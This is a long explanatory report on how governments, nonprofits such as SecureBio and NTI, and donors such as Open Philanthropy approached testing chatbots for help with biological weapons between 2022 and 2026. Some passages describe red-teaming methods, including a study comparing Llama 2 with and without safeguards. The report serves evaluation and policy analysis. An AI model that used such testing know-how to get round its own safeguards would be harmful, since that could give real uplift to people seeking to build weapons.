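| Who | Task concerning biology | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Report results of their own tests for help with biological weapons | Commerce to require this by 28 January 2024 |
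| Defense | Hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI and biosecurity | 27 February 2024 |
| Homeland Security | Evaluate how AI could help people make such weapons, and report to the president | 27 April 2024 |
| White House science office | Set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 27 April 2024 |
| Energy | Plan and build tools to test models for biological, chemical and nuclear threats | 26 July 2024 |
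| Commerce, through its standards institute (NIST) | Write guidance on red teaming and begin work on benchmarks, including for biosecurity | 26 July 2024 |

Only the Energy Department was given a task that clearly involved building its own tests. The Defense Department was to pay for a study, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology was to tell companies how to test. In the passages on these weapons, Health and Human Services, which funds most American research on pathogens, was only to be consulted about DNA orders. For the time being, the government would depend on what the companies chose to look for and what they found. Companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on whether their models could help with biological weapons, but the order didn't require them to do such tests.

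The reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology. They also counted a model as potentially dangerous if it could make weapons substantially easier for non-experts to obtain or use, even if its developer had added safeguards against this. Gryphon had tested Claude on much the same principle.

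Griffin's reporting led her to think that the early briefings started "a massive undertaking by government" on biological risk. The timing is consistent with this. In early May the official's list of risks did not include biology, and within days of the October order Harris warned in a speech about "AI-formulated bioweapons" that could endanger millions of lives. But the MIT exercise, the companies' lobbying and Amodei's testimony all came in between, and Griffin's sources had attended the briefing, so they might naturally see it as the beginning. The box probably helped make biology a priority, though nobody has published a draft or meeting minutes that link it to a particular line of the order.

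### Homeland Security's evaluation

Callahan's office finished its report to the president in late April 2024, almost exactly on time, and published it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. Her staff had talked to all the major developers of language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations, think tanks and academics, and had then shared the findings with the other departments. She told the Washington AI Network that AI had not yet made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, and she wanted standards in place before it did.

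This evaluation was a considered opinion. Callahan described conversations and consultation but never mentioned her staff putting questions to a model. Her conclusion was more reassuring than Casagrande's. It came three months after RAND and OpenAI published their inconclusive comparisons, which she may have read as good news.

Some developers had hired chemists and biologists, Callahan said, while others left the problem to their ordinary safety teams. She nevertheless advised against having the government red-team private companies' models, preferring to give the companies guidelines, benchmarks and a list of things to look for. She drew on her years as a privacy lawyer, when internet advertisers had all signed the same voluntary code and each had interpreted it to suit itself. FedScoop reported two related proposals: training model testers in these weapons after a background check or security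 clearance, and creating a standard framework for outsiders to test models before release.

### Britain's taskforce and the first government results

The British government decided much earlier to do its own testing. In April 2023, the same month as Casagrande's briefing, it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the danger of superhuman AI, chaired the taskforce, which recruited researchers who knew how to work with language models. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

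The taskforce came out of concern about AI in general, and biology was one of several subjects it covered, so it resembled Anthropic's project more than any biodefense programme. The institute published its first results in May 2024. Several of the models it tested answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. Like Gryphon's, these questions did not measure uplift.

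Harris had announced an American AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department, in November 2023. When Callahan spoke in July 2024, the institute had only just hired people to work on chemical and biological threats. The next month it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of joint tests of a new version of Claude, which included tasks in biology. These appear to be the first results the US government released from biology tests of a leading chatbot, about 19 months after officials saw the box.

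The Americans were slow, but not extraordinarily so compared with Britain. Britain had far more money and a clear instruction to test, and it still took 13 months from announcing its taskforce to publishing anything on biology.

### Why federal biodefense was not first

Lack of access to models explains only part of the delay. No agency could have tested GPT-4 in 2022 without an invitation from OpenAI, but from March 2023 a federal virologist could have opened an account and done what Esvelt's students did. The companies also seem to have been open to testing, since Callahan said that some of them had asked her office to come and look at their models.

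A better explanation is that no one was responsible for testing chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* points out that the United States has never had a single agency responsible for biosecurity. Homeland Security's office was meant to be its department's centre of expertise on these weapons, but Callahan's account of its work is mostly about training and equipment: radiation detectors for city police, support for the Secret Service, and some 200 deployments a year to places such as the party conventions. The office could have taken an interest in ChatGPT, but its staff had no particular reason to until the president told them to, and they then finished the work in six months.

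Staffing may also have mattered, though the evidence is mixed. Callahan said her office nearly lost its legal authority to exist in 2023, while it was working on the report for the president. That threat would have made it hard to start anything ambitious, but it cannot explain the delay in the spring, before the order that called for the report. The White House staff working on biological security was growing, and reached as many as 30 people by the end of Biden's term. Knowledge of language models was probably scarcer than expertise in biological security. Even Gryphon had needed Anthropic's help with the technical side, and few biodefense offices would have had anyone who could provide such help.

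Another possible reason for the delay is that federal biodefense officials were focused mainly on hostile states. The New York Times writes that the government has long planned for powerful adversaries releasing pathogens in the United States. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a chatbot that tutors novices. But the government had also worried about small groups since at least 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax and killed five people. Gryphon had considered such groups too in its federal study of gain-of-function research. The focus on states may have slowed some offices, but no official has given it as a reason.

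Some of the government's apparent inaction may reflect how it buys this kind of work. Agencies were used to hiring contractors such as Gryphon, so an official who wanted chatbots tested in 2023 would naturally have called Gryphon, as Anthropic did. Rush's list of clients suggests that at least one official called the firm.

### Federal testing and staff in 2026

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Testing continued under the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is still part of NIST. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration encouraged CAISI and other agencies to evaluate models for biological risks. CAISI can draw on TRAINS, a taskforce of several agencies that tests AI for national security risks. CSIS warned that the administration was at the same time proposing to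 cut the budgets of NIST and CAISI. In testimony to a House committee that December, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to give CAISI the resources to track what language models, AI agents and laboratory robots can do in biology.

Federal attention has since moved towards hacking. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a classified process for deciding which models need special scrutiny, and invites companies to let the government examine those models for 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the deciding factor is a model's ability in cyber operations. A model exceptional at virology but ordinary at hacking could therefore fall outside the scheme. Brianna Rosen, writing for IAPS, an AI policy institute, urged the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological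 and nuclear abilities as well. CAISI can still test models on biology under its agreements with companies, but those are voluntary, and the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require it to publish anything.

Many of the specialists have left. Former officials told The Washington Post, in an article published in August 2026, that the White House's biosecurity team shrank quickly after Trump returned to office, and that at times nobody there worked on the subject full-time. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. The administration also emptied the White House pandemic office, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. It broke up the parts of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. A White House official told The New York Times that some staff at the National Security Council and several agencies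 were still focused on biodefense.

The New York Times reported that federal budget requests for biodefense fell by nearly half in 2025, while the Council on Strategic Risks found that spending peaked in 2024 and then declined only slightly. Both can be true because Congress decides how much agencies get and can give them more than the president requests.

By August 2026 there were signs of renewed interest. Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI had also held several briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, so much of the information was coming from a company, as it had in April 2023.

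Some of the expertise has also moved to the companies. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who worked on pandemic response in Biden's White House, spent part of the summer of 2025 questioning an unreleased chatbot about pathogens for an AI company. His contract does not allow him to name the company, but he told The New York Times that the chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask".

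## What biosecurity nonprofits did in 2023: testing models or writing about them

Most of the best-known biosecurity nonprofits studied chatbots in 2023. They interviewed experts, held meetings and published recommendations, which often included testing the models. As far as public records show, only SecureBio ran its own tests.

### Seven groups and what they produced

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published the most detailed report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023). It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and an online workshop that August. NTI launched it in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*.

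The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) held a private meeting of about 50 people, including White House officials and staff from six AI companies. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published an analysis of where AI tools might help in the steps of a biological weapons effort, from intention to release (Nelson and Rose, *Report launch*). Helena, an American organisation that runs projects on global problems, consulted nearly 100 experts and then gathered senior figures at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy. Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* describes the consultation, the meeting and the resulting statement by Mark Dybul, a physician.

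| Group | Date | Output | How staff worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helena | From January 2023 | Six-month review, Bellagio meeting, statement | Consulted experts and used existing research |
| SecureBio, with MIT | June and October 2023 | Classroom exercise and follow-up on Llama 2 | Tested models |
| NTI | October 2023 | Report with recommendations | Interviewed experts, including developers' staff |
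| CLTR | 2023 | Step-by-step analysis | Argued from existing knowledge |
| Johns Hopkins | November and December 2023 | Private meeting, then a public summary | Discussed policy with developers and officials |
| Council on Strategic Risks | 2023 | A fellow co-wrote a paper on governing AI design tools | Argued from existing knowledge |
| CSET | 2022 | Two researchers took part in OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 | Tested for a developer, but not clearly on biology |

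The last two rows are the least certain. Tessa Alexanian, the fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, also took part in NTI's project, but her paper was about specialised design software, not chatbots. The two CSET researchers were Heather Frase and Andrew Lohn, and neither is known to have tested models on biology.

*A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples of red teaming by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic with Gryphon, and MIT, but none by another biosecurity nonprofit. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, also a nonprofit, wrote about the subject too. Its report *Security Considerations at the Intersection of Engineering Biology and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats language models as one of three concerns, alongside biological design and automated laboratories.

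The nonprofits may have done more in private, such as advising developers on what to ask a model, even if they published only policy advice. NTI's 27 named participants included Casagrande, Esvelt, Matheny, Logan Graham of Anthropic and Sarah Shoker of OpenAI, so its staff were talking to people who had run or sponsored most of the early tests. Some of the unnamed experts at Gryphon's workshops could also have come from these nonprofits.

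The overlap also means that the nonprofits' reports added little independent evidence. Carter and colleagues recorded a disagreement among experts, some of whom said that language models added very little to an internet search, but gave no measurements that could settle it. Helena's main example was the MIT exercise. Helena wrote that a chatbot issued step-by-step instructions for a layperson, which overstates what Soice and colleagues reported. It did acknowledge that the students might have managed as well without AI, given more time and training.

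Helena's review began a month before Gryphon started testing, but it set out to cover biological risks in general, and many of its experts pointed to the design and manufacture of genetic material. It is unclear when chatbots became part of the discussion, so the earlier start does not show that biosecurity specialists were ahead of Anthropic. The other publications appeared in June or later, too late to have prompted the work at OpenAI or Anthropic.

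NTI, Johns Hopkins and Helena each proposed a permanent body where AI developers and outside specialists could share information. NTI wanted an international forum, Johns Hopkins a forum for government and industry, and Helena a set of national and international task forces. Carter and colleagues said such a body was needed because the developers already working with biosecurity experts had few opportunities to learn from one another.

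### Sandbrink's analysis

Much of this writing used a distinction that Jonas Sandbrink drew in a June 2023 paper between language models and what he called biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data such as protein sequences. Specialists use these tools to design new proteins, and future versions might design whole organisms. Sandbrink expected language models to give more people access to existing methods of causing harm, and design tools to increase the harm that skilled groups could cause. Carter and colleagues adapted his chart of the two effects, and SecureBio later used the same terms to tell the US government about the risks.

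Chatbots and design tools need different tests. A tester can learn something about a chatbot by giving it to novices, but a design tool's output is only a proposal until someone makes it in a laboratory, and making it could be dangerous. The 2022 and 2023 tests described so far were all of language models.

Sandbrink described four ways a language model might help an untrained person. It could teach the person about dangerous subjects, combining many sources and raising points they had not thought to ask about. It could help plan how to obtain, modify and spread an agent. It could give laboratory instructions and suggest what had gone wrong. Later, it might direct laboratory robots and specialised software with little human help.

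His evidence for the teaching role was mostly historical. Besides citing the case of Aum Shinrikyo's biologist, Seiichi Endo, he suggested that a chatbot might have helped al-Qaeda's lead scientist, who specialised in food production, learn about possible agents, and might have helped Iraqi scientists put their anthrax into a more dangerous form. For planning, he relied on the MIT exercise and noted that it had no comparison group. He reported only one test of his own, in which he asked ChatGPT about the point that Endo apparently misunderstood.

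These cases are good evidence that some weapons efforts lacked information, but weaker evidence that a chatbot would have made them succeed. Each effort could have failed for several reasons, as Sandbrink acknowledged for Aum Shinrikyo. Sandbrink also already knew Endo's mistake when he asked ChatGPT about it. His query showed that ChatGPT could give the answer, but Endo would first have had to start a conversation in which it came up.

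Sandbrink also argued that chatbots could raise the risk even without giving good advice. If they make laboratory work seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, which raises the chance that somebody succeeds. If, for example, each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent with ten independent attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰) and about 10 per cent with 100, even though no individual has become more capable. An uplift trial would miss this effect because the researchers tell every participant to attempt the task. But neither Sandbrink nor anyone at SecureBio had evidence that chatbots were encouraging more people to try.

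In a version of his paper revised after Biden's executive order of October 2023, Sandbrink asked for careful comparisons between AI systems and the internet. He also asked for independent testing before release, including tests of models that someone had retrained or connected to other tools. He called OpenAI's work on GPT-4 a "prototype" of such testing.

### Why most groups did not test

None of these groups is known to have published its reasons for not testing chatbots. Carter and colleagues recorded the obstacles experts saw to testing in general. Those obstacles are well documented, but we can only infer that they held back any particular nonprofit.

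| Possible reason | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of creating hazardous records | Experts told NTI that test questions could guide an attacker | Documented as a general obstacle |
| Legal and ethical limits | Experts told NTI that some realistic tests would be illegal or irresponsible | Documented as a general obstacle |
| Confidentiality | NTI found that companies might not share technical details and that specialists avoided being specific | Documented as a general obstacle |
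| Cost | Anthropic's estimate of more than 100 expert hours per subject | Cost documented, deterrent effect inferred |
| No access to models without safeguards | Developers controlled the versions they gave to testers | Inferred |
| Too few technical staff | SecureBio enlarged its team to do this work | Inferred |
| A focus on policy | Most of the groups mainly produced advice and meetings | Inferred |

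People who had spent their careers trying to keep hazardous information from spreading probably worried a good deal about creating records of it. Some experts suggested replacing the dangerous questions with similar but harmless ones. Others replied that a model's safeguards might work well on the substitutes and fail on the real questions. A few experts complained to NTI that specialists' refusal to be specific had slowed work on safeguards and left the size of the risk uncertain.

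The law created a similar problem. Carter and colleagues gave the example of testing whether a model could acquire a controlled chemical. Acquiring one would be illegal, and ordering a harmless chemical instead would not fully show whether the model could do it. The GPT-4 tester who ordered a compound similar to a leukaemia drug had run into this limit. Asking a chatbot questions was easier to justify, and MIT's ethics board classed the follow-up to the classroom exercise as exempt.

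Lack of access is a less convincing explanation. Nonprofits could have used the same chatbots as Esvelt's students, although they could not easily have examined an unreleased model or a leading one without safeguards.

The time needed for testing also doesn't fully explain why the groups chose discussion over testing. The classroom exercise took no more than 12 person-hours. A six-hour meeting of 50 people takes 300 person-hours, about twice what Gryphon and Anthropic reported for their first project. The groups were evidently able to get experts' time for discussion.

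Technical skill was probably scarcer. Even in the follow-up by Gopal and colleagues, a single team member, Nathan Helm-Burger, retrained the model and kept it running, "on short notice with little backup". A policy group without someone like him could have typed questions into ChatGPT but would have struggled to do much more.

Most of these groups also existed to bring people together and advise governments, so they naturally responded to a new danger by writing reports. This may even have been a better use of their time in 2023 than testing models. The companies needed specialists to write questions, but governments also needed someone to explain what the tests were for, and few organisations had contacts in all three of AI, biology and government.

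### From advice to building tests, 2024–2026

Several of the groups continued much the same work. In June 2024, NTI gathered more than 25 experts in Cambridge, England, to set research priorities for safeguarding AI in biology. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) describes a workshop that Helena and RAND held for 22 people in Washington in January 2026. CLTR shifted its focus towards design tools. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, advised ministers on these tools. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* mentions work by CLTR and RAND on a register of their risks.

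The Johns Hopkins centre began advising on what the tests should measure. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues mainly objected that "bioweapons planning" is too vague to test. They wanted testers to concentrate on abilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, animals or plants, or to other widespread environmental harm, whether or not anyone intended it. To find those abilities, they took the National Academies' 2018 list of technical barriers and identified AI developments that might lower each one.

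This approach focuses scarce testing time on the worst outcomes and also covers accidents. But it could give little attention to a weapon that could kill many people without spreading from person to person. Pannu and colleagues also noted that, by July 2024, no outside group had published a biosecurity assessment of an AI model built specifically for biology.

SecureBio changed the most. In *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) told the US standards institute that SecureBio had expanded its technical team because of the past year's progress in AI. Citing the RAND and OpenAI studies, they wrote that current models did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, but they were concerned about how fast the models were improving. The studies were too small to support such a reassuring view of current models, and that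 view was unexpected from the group behind the classroom exercise.

They considered human red teaming hard to repeat on a large scale because people have to ask the questions and mark the answers. They proposed adding multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions that a second AI model would mark, and practical tasks. They also recommended scoring systems that measure gradual improvement, since an ability can seem to appear suddenly when a test counts only complete success.

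SecureBio then built several such tests. Its *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists the 2024 WMDP benchmark, a joint project to measure dangerous knowledge in models and make them "unlearn" it, and the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team said the team's main goal was to measure what the most advanced models can do in areas relevant to biosecurity.

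An undated guide for question writers on one of these tests shows how the work had changed since the hour in Esvelt's classroom. SecureBio paid specialists for each question they wrote about a practical laboratory problem, and required them to have done at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research. Each question had to be hard for a trained biologist from another field to answer, even after a serious literature search. Contributors could not use language models to draft their questions, because the questions might then end up in a model's training data. A contributor could also earn $200 for recommending another specialist who supplied at least five questions good enough to keep.

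Gryphon had worked for paying clients, but SecureBio said this test was mainly for governments and nonprofits, that donations and partnerships paid for it, and that developers would not be given the questions. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass. SecureBio also works with developers on safeguards, so it is not fully independent of the companies whose models it tests.

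## Grants that linked longtermist donors and biodefense experts

The foundation Open Philanthropy gave money to Gryphon, Esvelt's laboratory at MIT, SecureBio, RAND and OpenAI. Its main donor also invested in Anthropic. AI companies may have found biodefense experts through these connections, or they may have needed no help finding them because there were so few.

### A funder concerned with both pandemics and AI

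Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises rich donors on which grants to make. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion.

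Coefficient Giving compares causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little other donors spend on it, and how much additional funding would help. A deliberate pandemic could affect people in every country, with or without AI. The organisation expects progress in synthetic biology to increase the risk of new biological weapons. It was already supporting Esvelt's research in March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT.

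Open Philanthropy put biosecurity and AI under the same heading, global catastrophic risks. Andrew Snyder-Beattie led its biosecurity work, and Luke Muehlhauser led its AI governance grants. Only part of its giving is longtermist. It has also paid for malaria vaccine trials, campaigns for farm animals and efforts to get more housing built.

### Grants to organisations involved in the early tests

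| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | General support and a partnership on safety |
| Esvelt's laboratory | March 2019 | $1,000,000 | Catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare |
| Gryphon | May 2020 | $2,000,000 | Data on laboratory safety |
| Esvelt's laboratory | March 2021 | $1,000,000 | Biosecurity |
| Esvelt's laboratory | December 2022 | $2,648,881 | Biosecurity, mainly early detection of threats |
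| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Training in technology policy, and a research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a centre on China |
| SecureBio | Uncertain | $1,420,937 | Reducing risks from advanced biotechnology |
| RAND | Uncertain | $14,000,000 | Biosecurity research and training |

Gryphon's grant paid for three years of research on laboratory safety measures to make catastrophic accidents less likely, according to Open Philanthropy's *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research*. The foundation did not mention AI. Good Ventures' *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research* lists the same amount, date and purpose.

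Esvelt's laboratory had received about $4.6 million by the end of 2022. Good Ventures' record of the first grant lists a broad range of subjects, but *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab — Kevin Esvelt’s Research (2021)* describes a narrower purpose, biosecurity. Good Ventures describes the largest grant as mainly for early detection and dates a later gift of $264,000 to December 2022. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy also made four grants totalling $451,571 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, for its work with Esvelt's group.

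Open Philanthropy granted SecureBio $1,420,937, but the date is uncertain, so the grant is not evidence that the foundation was supporting SecureBio before the classroom exercise.

RAND's money came as gifts for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* dates Open Philanthropy's first gift to April 2023. Matheny divided it between a training programme and a fund for research on technology and security. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the second gift to October, and Open Philanthropy says it covered a wider range of projects. Muehlhauser recommended both. Snyder-Beattie recommended the $14 million gift, which Open Philanthropy says Matheny set aside for biosecurity.

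Another longtermist donor, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, gave $1 million to RAND's technology and security centre in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. That was too late to have affected the early tests.

### Whether the grants paid for chatbot tests

Open Philanthropy funded at least one of the 2023 tests, the follow-up in which Gopal and colleagues compared Llama 2 with and without safeguards. None of the grant purposes in the table mentions that study, so the money may have come from a broader grant.

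RAND's exercise is the next most likely to have been funded by longtermist donors. RAND paid for it from gifts and its own operating income. The April 2023 gift arrived in time for the research that summer, but no public document connects it to the exercise. The October gift came in the month RAND published its interim report, too late to have paid for most of the work. Even if the April gift did fund the exercise, Matheny chose the project.

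The other tests have weaker links to the grants. The classroom exercise cost almost nothing beyond Esvelt's time, some of which the foundation may have been funding. Gryphon's three-year grant would have run until about May 2023, overlapping with the firm's first few months of work on Claude, but Anthropic hired Gryphon for that work. OpenAI's three-year grant began in 2017, so it would have ended about two years before anyone tested GPT-4.

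By 2025 Open Philanthropy was openly paying for AI testing. In March 2025 it gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how a group of experts would do on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. It classed this grant as AI work, but *SecureBio — General Support* shows that it had classed a $4 million grant for SecureBio's general costs four months earlier as biosecurity. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists a $10 million gift to RAND in September 2025.

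The foundation published a grant as small as $37,000, so it would probably have published any grant made specifically for a chatbot test in 2022 or 2023. The absence of such a grant suggests that it did not commission the early tests directly, though general funding can pay for specific projects, as it did for the Llama 2 study.

### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, then a nonprofit, first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. The foundation proposed $30 million in general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. The risks it had in mind included deliberate misuse of AI as well as accidents.

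Open Philanthropy also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups concerned about the risks of AI, which is good evidence that it intended to introduce people to one another. But the example it gave was the Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees, and it did not mention biodefense specialists.

The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, and Christiano founded ARC, which tested GPT-4 before its release.

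Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The conservative Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) adds that Moskovitz took part in the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. It reports that he moved his stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The Examiner is the only source here for the amounts.

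As an investor in Anthropic, Moskovitz could make money if the company did well, and his foundation had supported Gryphon, the firm Anthropic hired. His ties to both companies are a reason to ask whether he or his advisers had any part in the choice, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Open Philanthropy acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it has generally not published these relationships since August 2017, and it removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect people's privacy. The page on Gryphon's grant lists no personal connections, but it would probably omit any that existed.

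### Jason Matheny's positions

Matheny had connections to OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND and the donors. Open Philanthropy funded RAND partly because it was impressed by his earlier work at CSET, the White House and IARPA, an intelligence research agency. Gryphon later presented its chatbot work to IARPA.

Matheny was the founding director of CSET, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner. He held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then led RAND. Two months after he left the White House, OpenAI began recruiting its testers, who included two CSET researchers.

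VentureBeat reported that Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help oversee the company, until the end of 2023. RAND tested two chatbots that year but did not name them, so readers cannot tell whether one was Claude. The inconclusive result did not support Anthropic's warnings, so the connection is unlikely to have biased the study in the company's favour.

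Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, emphasized these ties in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He wrote that Matheny was still an Anthropic trustee, which VentureBeat's account contradicts. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But he was right that the foundation had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work connected with AI, since the two gifts that year total that amount.

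Matheny is the most plausible person to have put AI companies in touch with biodefense experts. He had worked in biosecurity, commented on OpenAI's system card and sponsored a study that Gryphon collaborated on. But no published account describes him introducing Gryphon to Anthropic, and he could have known Gryphon from his own career, without a donor's help.

### The Politico articles and the replies

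In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had such a fellow. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to fund staff this way.

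Critics told Politico that this network was directing Washington's attention to long-term dangers, and they feared Congress would neglect rules that would restrict AI companies sooner. VentureBeat reported that a later Politico article quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher in Washington who called the funders' influence "an epic infiltration".

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI. According to Cruz's letter, the articles described substantial written drafts from RAND, particularly for the part containing the biology tasks. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND's involvement is not in dispute, but Cruz's letter is a partisan account of how much of the text RAND wrote.

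The Horizon Institute, which placed fellows with Open Philanthropy's support, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or select people for their ideology. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The placements show that both parties wanted the fellows, but not what the fellows thought about AI, and a programme may not need to screen for particular opinions if most applicants already hold them.

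Others defended the independence of the people whom critics thought the donors had influenced. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that the diversity of views there would frustrate anyone trying to push an ideology. He considered effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and has many longtermist members, "not particularly helpful" for AI policy. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had been studying the risks long before effective altruists arrived and that nobody had duped them. His company had taken no philanthropic money, but it sold AI testing and so stood to benefit if officials took the risks seriously.

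The political analyst Ian Bremmer thought it wrong to assume that efforts to keep model weights secure were driven only by cynical business motives. But he warned that every other risk looks small compared with the end of the world. This is a reasonable concern about how Congress spends its time, but it fits biological weapons poorly, because governments had worried about them for decades without any longtermist argument.

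Politico's reporting is good evidence that donors helped shape the debate in Washington in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about how the tests began, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both started testing months before the first article appeared.

### Whether the money built the network

A grant shows that two organisations were acquainted, but not that one commissioned the other's later work. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity staff knew Gryphon by May 2020, and the foundation had Gryphon's staff review its description of the grant before publishing it. But nobody has published an email or a recollection in which the foundation recommended the firm to an AI company.

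The donors' money may have created a network through which AI companies found biodefense experts. Alternatively, the donors may have funded the few groups capable of this work, which any company looking for experts would have found anyway.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Donors' network | Companies with close ties to the donors would turn to their biosecurity grantees | Anthropic did; OpenAI is not known to have done so in 2022 |
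| Donors' network | Someone in the network would have introduced them | No public account of an introduction |
| Few capable groups | The experts would have had strong reputations before the grants | True of Gryphon and Esvelt |
| Few capable groups | Clients outside the network would choose them too | True of Gryphon, which governments also hired |

Anthropic's hiring of a grantee is weak evidence for either explanation, because both predict it. Suppose, for illustration, that Open Philanthropy had funded eight of the ten groups able to do the work. A company choosing at random would pick a grantee 80 per cent of the time, and a company relying on the donors' network would always pick one. Someone who initially thought the explanations equally likely should then give the network explanation a probability of about 56 per cent (1 ÷ 1.8). If the foundation had funded only two of the ten, that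 probability would be about 83 per cent (1 ÷ 1.2). Nobody has published a count of the capable groups, so the strength of this evidence is unknown.

OpenAI's choices in 2022 are a better test of the network explanation. OpenAI had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy and had given the foundation a seat on its board, so if the explanation were right, it should have turned to Gryphon or Esvelt for GPT-4. Neither Casagrande nor Esvelt was among the testers it named, and OpenAI is not known to have worked with Gryphon until later. It did use ARC and two researchers from CSET, so the network may have helped it find people who worked on AI risk and security policy, but there is little sign that it found biodefense experts that way.

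Gryphon fits the second explanation better. Its federal study of gain-of-function research was easy to find and came years before the 2020 grant. Esvelt was also well known before his first grant, though no AI company had to find him for the classroom exercise.

The donors probably did more to increase the testing and research that specialists at SecureBio and RAND could do than to help a company find those specialists. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio several million dollars, which it needed to keep a technical team. RAND had existed for decades, but the 2023 gifts gave Matheny money he could direct towards AI and biosecurity as he chose.

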